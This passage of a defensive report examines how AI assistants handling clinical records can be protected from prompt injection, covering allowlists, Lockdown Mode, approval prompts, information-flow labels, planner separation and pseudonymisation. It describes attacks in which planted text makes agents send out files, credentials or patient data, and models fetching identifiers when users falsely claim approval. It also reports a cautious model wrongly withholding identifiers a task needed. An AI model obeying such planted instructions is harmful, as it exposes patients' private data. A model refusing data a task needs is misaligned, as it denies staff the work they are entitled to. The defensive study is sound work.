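Claude Cowork had a flaw of this kind, which let an injection upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that adding a domain to the list is a "capability grant", because it makes every function on that domain available to an attacker. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy, a program that relays traffic. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the session token issued to that user's virtual machine, so the attacker's account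 key no longer works there. A clinic could apply the same idea by permitting the guideline site's published pages but not its comment form.

OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations records public addresses. An agent can open any address the crawler has recorded, because it probably doesn't contain the user's private data. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. In the clinic, a published page about warfarin would open normally, but the crawler wouldn't have recorded an address containing the patient's name and diagnosis. It might not have recorded the results page for a search on two particular drugs either, so the doctor would see some warnings about legitimate searches.

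OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak the user's data through the URLs it fetches. Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but says that small amounts of information can still get out, and that OpenAI's developers might forget to use it in a new feature.

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's page-fetching tool, which could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. As an exception, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison reports that Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had removed the exception by July 2026.

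### Lockdown Mode

Some products let users switch off most outbound routes at once. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations, including users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. A doctor could still upload a letter, get a summary and consult saved guidelines, although the guidelines might be out of date.

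OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that an injection can still reach the model and distort its answer, and it doesn't promise that no data will escape. In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode leaves some connected apps on, and administrators have to decide which actions to permit. OpenAI advises against any action that writes where an attacker might see the result, which would rule out writing to the clinic's shared booking page. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

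Willison (2026) wrote that the mode "looks really good". It suits the clinic's basic task, because summarising a letter doesn't require a live connection. A clinic that wants its assistant to book appointments would have to reopen some of the routes.

### Human confirmation

Many agents ask the user for approval before doing something risky. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

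Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports a better test. An outside company replaced one permission request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to support making that reviewer the default, and the test used commands rather than outgoing patient data. But people would have to catch far more than 13.6% for a clinic to rely on them.

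People also approve requests they can't judge. In the CellShock attack on Claude for Excel, the approval request showed a range of cells but not the formula that would leak the data. A doctor who sees "Allow the assistant to open a web page?" can't tell whether the assistant is looking up a drug or leaking data. Anthropic decided that it couldn't expect typical users of Claude Cowork to assess technical commands, so it put the agent's code inside a fixed boundary.

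A confirmation request is more useful when it shows the data about to be sent. When OpenAI's software detects that an agent would send a third party information from the conversation, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A doctor who sees a patient's name and "HIV positive" next to an unfamiliar web address has enough information to refuse.

Another option is to ask the user for approval less often. In Anthropic's Plan Mode, the user reviews the agent's whole plan before it starts. If the doctor approves a plan before the assistant opens the letter, the plan can't contain anything from the letter. This protects the patient only if software then prevents the assistant from departing from the plan.

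Asking the user to confirm doesn't help when the attacker has fooled the user too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and file access would have stopped the theft.

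### The Rule of Two

Meta published a simple policy for agents in October 2025, called the Rule of Two. During one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, which usually means human approval. The rule is similar to Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader, covering changes such as deleting a file as well as sending data.

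Under this rule, the clinic's assistant could read the letter and the record and summarize them, but it couldn't open web pages. To look up a drug, the doctor would start a new session without the letter or the record and type in the drug names. The clinic could check compliance just by looking at which documents and tools each session had. The separation could still fail if the assistant saved notes from the first session and loaded them into the second, because the notes could contain both the planted paragraph and the diagnosis.

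The rule is harder to use when a task, such as replying to another practice, needs all three properties. The clinic then has to rely on human approval, despite its weaknesses.

### The clinic's letter with labels

Information flow control can make finer distinctions by checking each action against labels on the data. FIDES, a design by Microsoft researchers, gives data an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme.

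When the assistant combines data, the result gets the stricter version of each label. It counts as trusted only if all of its sources were trusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. Suppose the record is trusted and only the clinic may read it. The letter is untrusted, and both the clinic and the practice that sent it may read it. Whatever the assistant writes after reading both is untrusted, and its permitted readers are:

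{clinic} ∩ {clinic, sending practice} = {clinic}

Before sending a message, the software applies two tests. The integrity test checks whether the decision to send, and details such as the address, came only from trusted data. The confidentiality test checks whether every recipient is allowed to read the message. Kim and colleagues' rule against data theft lets a message through if it passes either test. A doctor can therefore choose to send confidential data to someone new, but an attacker's text can't make the software send it.

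| What the assistant tries to do | Integrity test | Confidentiality test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the doctor a summary of the letter and record | Fails | Passes | Allowed |
| Open an address taken from the letter, with the diagnosis in it | Fails | Fails | Stopped |
| Email the record to a specialist the doctor named, before opening the letter | Passes | Fails | Allowed |
| Email the sending practice a reply that draws on the record | Fails | Fails | Stopped |
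| Look up the patient's drugs on a public site, after reading both documents | Fails | Fails | Stopped |

The software stops the theft in the second row without detecting the attack in the letter. It also stops the last two actions, which are ordinary work, so the doctor would have to approve them. The drug lookup would pass the integrity test if the assistant did it before opening the letter.

### Enforcement in the operating system

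These tests are easy to apply to a tool such as "send email", because the software knows in advance what the tool will do. But many agents also use a shell, which runs typed commands, and a single command can start programs that read many files and contact many sites. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh to apply the labels to whatever a command actually does:

1. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can monitor all file access and network traffic. The command starts with the label of everything the agent has read so far.
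2. Each file the command opens and each site it contacts can make that label stricter.
3. Before a network request leaves, Flowsh compares the label with the destination. It doesn't send a request that breaks the rules, because it couldn't take the data back afterwards.
4. Changes to files wait in a temporary layer until the command finishes. Flowsh then applies them or asks the user.
5. The command's output and any changed files keep the final label, including in later sessions.

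Flowsh treats even a request to read a page as a way to send data, because the web address can include that data. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI agents that were only supposed to read the web but wrote to a public wiki.

The researchers tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks, such as answering questions from emails and scheduling a meeting, with an agent running on GPT-6.2 Sol. They also built 19 attacks. Eight tried to send out confidential data, and the other 11 tried to overwrite protected files. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the attacker's text.

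| Defence | Tasks completed, no approvals available | Attack success, no approvals available | Tasks completed with approvals | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 94.1% | 100% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Labels on the agent only | 35.3% | 0% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
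| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

Without approvals, Flowsh stopped all 40 attack runs and completed more tasks than the other defences that stopped every attack. With approvals, it completed nearly as many tasks as the sandbox that allows everything, but that result assumes an approver who refuses every attack and accepts everything else. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that. Flowsh's best feature may be how rarely it requests approval. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first request to the user was about the attack.

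For the clinic, the average matters less than the result for tasks that combine untrusted and confidential data, as the letter and the record do. The agent completed 6 of 27 runs of these tasks (22%) without approvals and 21 of 27 (78%) with them. When a task used only trusted data, even confidential data, or used untrusted data but nothing confidential, the agent completed it every time without approvals. Flowsh would still allow the doctor's summary, because it stays inside the clinic. It mainly interferes when the agent has to send something afterwards.

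Flowsh's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. If the labels are right and the sandbox works, data that an attacker's text has influenced can't go to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Tasks took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh than in the sandbox that allows everything.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defense that a company can add to an existing agent without changing its code. Argus works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open a file or a connection. It records what the user asked for and blocks operations that don't fit that request. It then reports what it blocked to the agent, so the agent can try to finish the task another way.

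Across four models, Argus had a defence success rate of 61.1% to 100%, and the agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their utility. Argus interferes with legitimate work much less than Flowsh, but its guarantee is weaker because it sometimes judges whether an operation matches the user's request, and can get that wrong, whereas Flowsh compares labels. The two studies used different attacks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

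### Keeping the planner away from the letter

Everything the assistant does after reading the letter counts as untrusted. Some designs avoid this by using one model to decide what to do and another to read the outside text.

In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent must specify the information it needs before a tool returns anything. For the letter, it might request the patient's complaint and a list of medications. A temporary worker agent reads the letter and fills in those fields, and the main agent never sees the original text. If the worker tries to use a tool that could change or send something, another model, which doesn't see the letter either, compares that step with the user's request.

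On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%. The agent completed 64.4% of legitimate tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% without a defence, perhaps because it had less text to distract it. Automated attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% in the simulated bank. GPT-4o-mini is long outdated, so the change in these rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

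AgentSys guarantees only that the raw text stays out of the main agent's context. A field meant for the patient's complaint can still contain an instruction, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Their software also accepts any answer in a valid data format, without checking that it contains only the requested fields. Even so, the separation provides most of the protection. Attack success was only 2.2% without the checking model and the step that removes suspected instructions.

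CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and other researchers, separates the two jobs more strictly. The planning model sees only the doctor's request and writes a short program, for example to fetch the letter, extract the findings and show them to the doctor. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. The planted paragraph can't add a step, because the program was written before the second model read the letter. If the program sends a message to an address found in the letter, the software still treats the address as untrusted, and a rule can block the message.

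FIDES also hides untrusted results from the planner by storing them in labelled variables. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planner choose its next step as the work proceeds.

When Wen and colleagues reran CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of legitimate tasks. CaMeL's own paper, *Defeating prompt injections by design*, reports a far smaller loss, from 84% of tasks completed without the defense to 77% with it. GPT-4o-mini may have been poor at writing the programs that CaMeL requires. CaMeL is also difficult to add to an existing product because, as Kashyap and colleagues point out, developers would have to rebuild the software that runs the agent.

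An injection can also take effect in a later request. The assistant might save a phrase from the letter on Monday and use it in a plan on Thursday. *SPA* (2026) deals with this by fixing a complete plan before any tool runs and keeping the labels on saved results from one request to the next.

### Where the guarantees stop

Like AttriGuard, these designs struggle with a request such as "deal with this letter", because the next step depends on the letter's contents. The planner has to read the letter to know what to do, but once it has, it fails the integrity test. Wen and colleagues let worker agents choose further steps under the checking model's supervision, which again relies on a model's judgement. Kim and colleagues instead have the user decide. One request that names the data and the recipient should be easier to judge than a dozen vague ones, but they say nobody has yet verified whether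 this information improves people's decisions.

The rules also can't stop a flow that somebody has permitted. The lender in the earlier example automatically emails loan applicants, and labels would at first block an email that drew on its internal fraud checks. If the lender then exempted all emails to applicants so that staff didn't have to approve each one, the planted paragraph could again leak the suspicion about the payslip. A narrower exception, for a standard letter with a blank for the missing document, would let the attacker leak much less.

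Trusted instructions can be harmful too. The employee in Anthropic's exercise entered the attacker's prompt personally, so software would probably have labelled it trusted. Flowsh's usual rule lets trusted instructions send confidential data anywhere. Kim and colleagues reply that an administrator can remove that permission, so that every message has to pass the confidentiality test, but that this leads to more approval requests.

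All of this depends on correct labels. If the clinic files the letter in the patient's record and its software labels the whole record trusted, the paragraph becomes trusted too. Flowsh reduces this risk by storing labels with files, and an administrator can set it to treat any unlabelled file as untrusted and private. But Flowsh gives a whole website one label, even a site such as GitHub, where anyone can post. Kim and colleagues suggest that more detailed labels could come from the login a request uses or from the site itself.

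Labels can also block harmless requests. Flowsh, for example, counts a file as read once a command opens it, even if nothing in the file affected the result. Its designers accept these false alarms because tracking data inside each program would be slower and harder to build.

Finally, an agent can reveal something about private data by its choice of which permitted pages to open. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that four existing defences, including FIDES, barely reduced this leak, but that fetching pages without regard to the private data cut it by more than half.

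## Does it help to keep identities away from the model?

Those controls all try to stop a fooled assistant from sending data. A clinic can also make the data less valuable to whoever receives it. If the assistant never has a patient's name and HIV diagnosis in its context at the same time, the planted paragraph can't make it send them together. The attacker might receive only "PATIENT_1: HIV positive", with a code in place of the name.

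Keeping identities away from the model is a form of data minimisation, which means giving a system only the data its task requires. It works best against an attacker who doesn't know whose record the assistant will open, such as one who tampers with a treatment guideline. It does much less against someone who tampers with a particular patient's referral letter and, as in CLIOPATRA, already knows the name. To protect that patient, the clinic would have to withhold the diagnosis or close the routes by which data can leave.

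### Replacing names with codes

Software on the clinic's own computers can replace each name, address and record number with a code before the model reads anything. The software keeps a private table that matches each code to its real value. The model writes a summary about PATIENT_1, and the software puts the name back on the doctor's screen.

The clinic's software should restore names only in text for staff and in messages to approved recipients. If it restores them in everything the assistant writes, including emails and web addresses, it will put the patient's real name into the request to the attacker.

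The software also has to find every name. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested five existing tools on invented documents, including medical discharge summaries. The best tool for each language left at least one whole item, such as a name or an ID number, visible in 61% of Russian documents and 58% of UK English ones. The tools caught most items, but a UK document contained about 26. Even a tool that catches each item 98% of the time would miss at least one in 41% of such documents (1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.41, if the misses are independent).

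Beskorovainyi also built a new tool, which left a whole item visible in only 0.2% to 0.3% of documents. However, those documents came from the same generator that Beskorovainyi used while developing the tool, and the study didn't include any real documents.

Restoring the names can go wrong too. Two small models wrote summaries and replies from the coded documents. In English, the new tool failed to restore one code in 760 answers. In Russian, where surnames change their endings, about a quarter of the answers contained a wrongly restored name. One of the models also produced codes that the tool had never issued, 21 times in English and 85 times in Russian. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a method that restores a code only if it matches an entry in the private table and passes further checks. The doctor may then see an unexplained code rather than the wrong person's name.

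The most dangerous error in a clinic would be a real name in the wrong place, such as a summary that swaps a patient with a relative. Beskorovainyi's scoring could have missed this, because it checked that the right name appeared in the answer but not where.

Codes can also remove information that the model needs. A doctor may want to know how long a patient has taken a drug, which the model can't work out if codes have replaced the dates. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) instead uses realistic substitutes and shifts dates by a secret amount. If the model calculates a follow-up date from a shifted one, the software can shift the result back. Software can also replace an exact age with a range. In *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026), ranges leaked no more than codes did, but models still answered only 3.3% of questions about exact values correctly, compared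 with none with codes.

### Choosing the data in advance

A clinic can also load only the parts of the record that the task requires. It needs to choose them before the assistant reads the letter, or the planted paragraph could influence the choice.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate model to pick the data relevant to the user's request before a second model talks to the outsider. In the test, an outsider tried to get private data by inventing a situation that would justify sharing it, such as an alien invasion. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the private data without the attack and 45% with it. With the separate model choosing the data, the agent protected 97%. Gemini Ultra is long outdated, but the protection comes mainly from choosing the data before the conversation with the outsider starts, because the second model can't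 reveal data it never received.

Like the planners in the previous section, this design struggles with a request such as "deal with this letter".

The choice is also hard because one field can reveal another. If the clinic withholds the diagnosis but loads the medication list, the HIV drugs on the list will suggest the diagnosis.

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the version of each prompt that revealed the least personal information while still producing an acceptable answer. For GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the personal details in everyday prompts and make another 8.6% vaguer. In multiple-choice medical and legal questions, they could delete 97.1%.

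These figures probably overstate what a clinic could remove. The researchers used only exam questions that every model had already answered correctly five times, and real records are less tidy. Their search also compares the answer to each censored prompt with the answer to the full prompt, so it can identify unnecessary details but can't keep them from the model. When the researchers asked models to predict which details they needed, the models usually kept too many.

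Software can also trim the data in each field before the agent sends it. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist. The agent's request to the weather service contains the full name and address of a cancer centre, which the software cuts to "New York, NY". In the paper's tests on three older models, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained unnecessary private data. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced this to between 36% and 76%.

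The software reduced Li and Xu's measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92% without making any of the 307 tool calls invalid. But its standard version recognised fewer than half of direct identifiers, and the study excluded prompt injection. A browsing tool can't work without a web address, so the software might not remove a diagnosis that an injection had added to the address.

### "Accessed, never disclosed"

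A stricter arrangement puts identifiers behind a separate tool, so the assistant has to request them. *Accessed, never disclosed* (November 2026) tested whether models avoid calling such a tool when the task doesn't require it.

The researchers created 100 synthetic patient records and gave five models three tools. One tool returned identifiers such as names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and the other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. Four of the nine tasks, such as looking up a record number, required identifiers, while the rest, such as assessing kidney function or checking for drug interactions, could be done without them.

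The researchers varied the model's standing instructions across four levels: an order to gather everything available, no policy, a short instruction to avoid unnecessary identifiers, and a formal policy that restricted the identifier tool. They also worded the user's message in seven ways. Some messages just made the request, while others claimed urgency or authority, told the model to ignore its privacy rules, or said that someone had already approved every tool call. Including rewordings, they ran 374,000 trials.

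In each trial, the model chose its tools and then wrote an answer from what they returned. The researchers counted a trial as silent access if the model fetched identifiers but none appeared in the answer. The table covers only the tasks that needed no identifiers and gives the range across DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus.

| Standing instructions | Three models: fetched identifiers | Three models: silent access | GPT-5.5: fetched identifiers |
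|---|---|---|---|
| Gather everything | 13.8–96.9% | 5.8–29.4% | 20.9% |
| The other three levels combined | 10.5–24.4% | 5.5–10.4% | 0.2% |
| Strictest policy only | 1.3–6.7% | 1.1–6.2% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched an identifier it didn't need, even when instructed to gather everything. The other models' results depended heavily on the user's message. Outside the "gather everything" level, the three models in the table fetched identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with a plain request, but in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed the tool calls were approved. Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access occurred when the user claimed approval or tried to override the rules.

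The extra data had no clear benefit. Answers were about equally complete whether or not the model had fetched identifiers.

The researchers then added a check that ran before the identifier tool. They tested it on requests DeepSeek V4 Pro had made under the strictest policy.

| Who decides whether the request is necessary | Silent access | Necessary requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.72% | 0% |
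| DeepSeek V4 Pro itself | 0.02% | 1.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.57% |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0% | 0% |

These results are a best case, because the researchers gave the checks the same criterion they had used to label the tasks, so the fixed rule couldn't have made a mistake. But the fixed rule does show that a clinic may not need a model for this check. If the task is known to be summarising a letter, the software can switch the identifier tool off.

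The study's main limitation here is that it applied pressure only through the user's message, not through instructions planted in a document. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that a false claim of approval in a letter could also work, but nobody has measured how often. The two model-based checks might be vulnerable too, because their input includes the requesting model's reasoning, which could repeat the letter's claims. A fixed rule avoids this risk because it doesn't take the letter's text as input.

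Silent access can expose data to prompt injection even when the answer doesn't reveal it. Suppose the doctor asks about a drug interaction in the morning, and the assistant fetches the patient's name without using it. Neither the doctor nor an output filter notices, because the answer doesn't mention the name. But the name stays in the assistant's context, so if the assistant opens the letter later in the same session, the planted paragraph can make it send the name with the diagnosis.

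### Removing names doesn't make a record anonymous

The study could separate identifiers from clinical data because its records were synthetic. Real notes mix the two, and even a note without a name contains dates, places and illnesses that together may match only one person.

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) explained how someone could use ZIP code, birth date and sex to match medical data without names to a public voter list. The table shows how many Americans such details probably single out. The lower figure in the first row is from Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, which repeated the calculation with the 2000 census instead of the 1990 one. The other figures are Sweeney's, as reported by Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*.

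| Known details | Share of the US population |
|---|---|
| Birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code | 87% (Sweeney), 63% (Golle) |
| Birth date, sex and town | 53% |
| Birth date, sex and county | 18% |

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give a formula for the chance that a person's details are unique. If a random person has the same details with probability *p*, and the population is *n*, the chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For a clinic with 10,000 patients whose birth dates are spread evenly over 100 years, *p* is 1/36,500:

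(1 − 1/36,500)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.76

About three-quarters of the patients would therefore have a birth date that nobody else at the clinic shares. A colleague who knew where one of them was registered and their birthday could probably recognise the record.

One more detail can make an identification much more certain. Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, from his ZIP code, birth date and sex. Rocher and colleagues calculated that this match had a 77% chance of being right, and that knowing he had five children would have raised it to 99.8%. They estimated that 15 such details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans.

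A rare illness can also identify someone in a dataset without names. In one of their examples, an employer knows that a man in Berkeley has breast cancer, finds the only matching record, and learns that his treatment has failed.

Language models make it easier to extract clues to a person's identity from ordinary prose. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used standard software to remove the identifiers from 222,949 clinical notes at a New York hospital, then trained a small model to guess what was missing. It recovered the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time. It also predicted the patient's part of the city almost as well from the cleaned notes as from the originals (78 against 83, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). Given only the diagnosis, it scored 59.

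The researchers estimated that an attacker who matched these guesses to a list of patients could pick the right person up to 0.34% of the time. This is about 37 times better than their baseline, but only about one patient in 300, and it assumes that the attacker has the hospital's full list of patients. On the other hand, the model was a small one from 2018 and guessed only six attributes.

Current agents can search the web to work out who an anonymized person is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their real identities, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted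 interviews, though the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

Most patients would be harder to find than people who had published their identities and written many posts. The amount of leaked text also matters. "PATIENT_1: HIV positive" gives an agent almost nothing to search for, but a full page about the same patient's job, family and travels might give it enough. Codes therefore protect patients much better against the short leak described earlier than against the leak of a whole record.

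A model trained on real records can also link a name to a diagnosis itself. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,000 notes that still contained names. They then gave it a patient's name, birth date, last visit, doctor and practice, which an appointment reminder might contain. The model's output distinguished patients who had HIV from those who didn't with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. When given only public facts such as age and occupation, the model did no better than chance. A clinic that hides names from its assistant should therefore also ask what the supplier trained it on.

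### When the task needs the name

Some work requires identifiers. A specialist has to know whom a referral is about, and someone has to check that an incoming letter is filed in the right record. Ordinary software can do part of this by matching record numbers before the model reads anything and adding the name to a finished letter. But a model that is given only codes can't detect that an incoming letter is about another patient with a similar name.

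Even when identifiers are available, a cautious model can fail to fetch the ones it needs. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers unnecessarily, but when instructed to avoid them unless strictly necessary, it failed to fetch them in 15.4% of the cases where the task required them.

The automatic checks wrongly blocked far fewer requests, but even a 1.25% error rate would annoy staff who look up patients all day. *Accessed, never disclosed* recommends letting staff override a refusal and logging each override, because they may otherwise work around the check. The override should be a button outside the conversation, since typed claims that someone had approved the request fooled the models in the study.

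*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* warns that stronger privacy protection often substantially reduces clinical performance. However, the review also covers methods much more invasive than withholding identities, such as adding noise during training. Leaving a name out of a question about kidney function has very little effect on the answer, but leaving out an age or a date can change it.

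### Decoy records and access logs

A clinic can also plant data to help it detect a theft. *Accessed, never disclosed* replaced every identifier in its records with an invented value and kept a list of the replacements, so it could search each answer for those values and identify the source of any match.

A real clinic could add a few records for patients who don't exist. Nobody would have a reason to open them, so any access would be suspicious, and a decoy name in outgoing traffic would be strong evidence of a leak. The clinic would need to choose the invented details carefully. The study's fake Social Security numbers came from a range that the US government can issue, so some could belong to real people.

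Decoys are most useful against an assistant that searches many records. The planted paragraph in the clinic's letter would never retrieve a decoy, because it takes data only from the record the doctor has already opened. A search for exact values can also miss a decoy that the model has paraphrased or disguised.

The access log also misses a theft from a record the doctor has already opened. But if the model has to use a separate tool to get identifiers, and the log also records the task behind each request, a request for the patient's name in the middle of a drug check stands out. *Accessed, never disclosed* recommends such logs but didn't test them, so it's not known how many thefts they would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.
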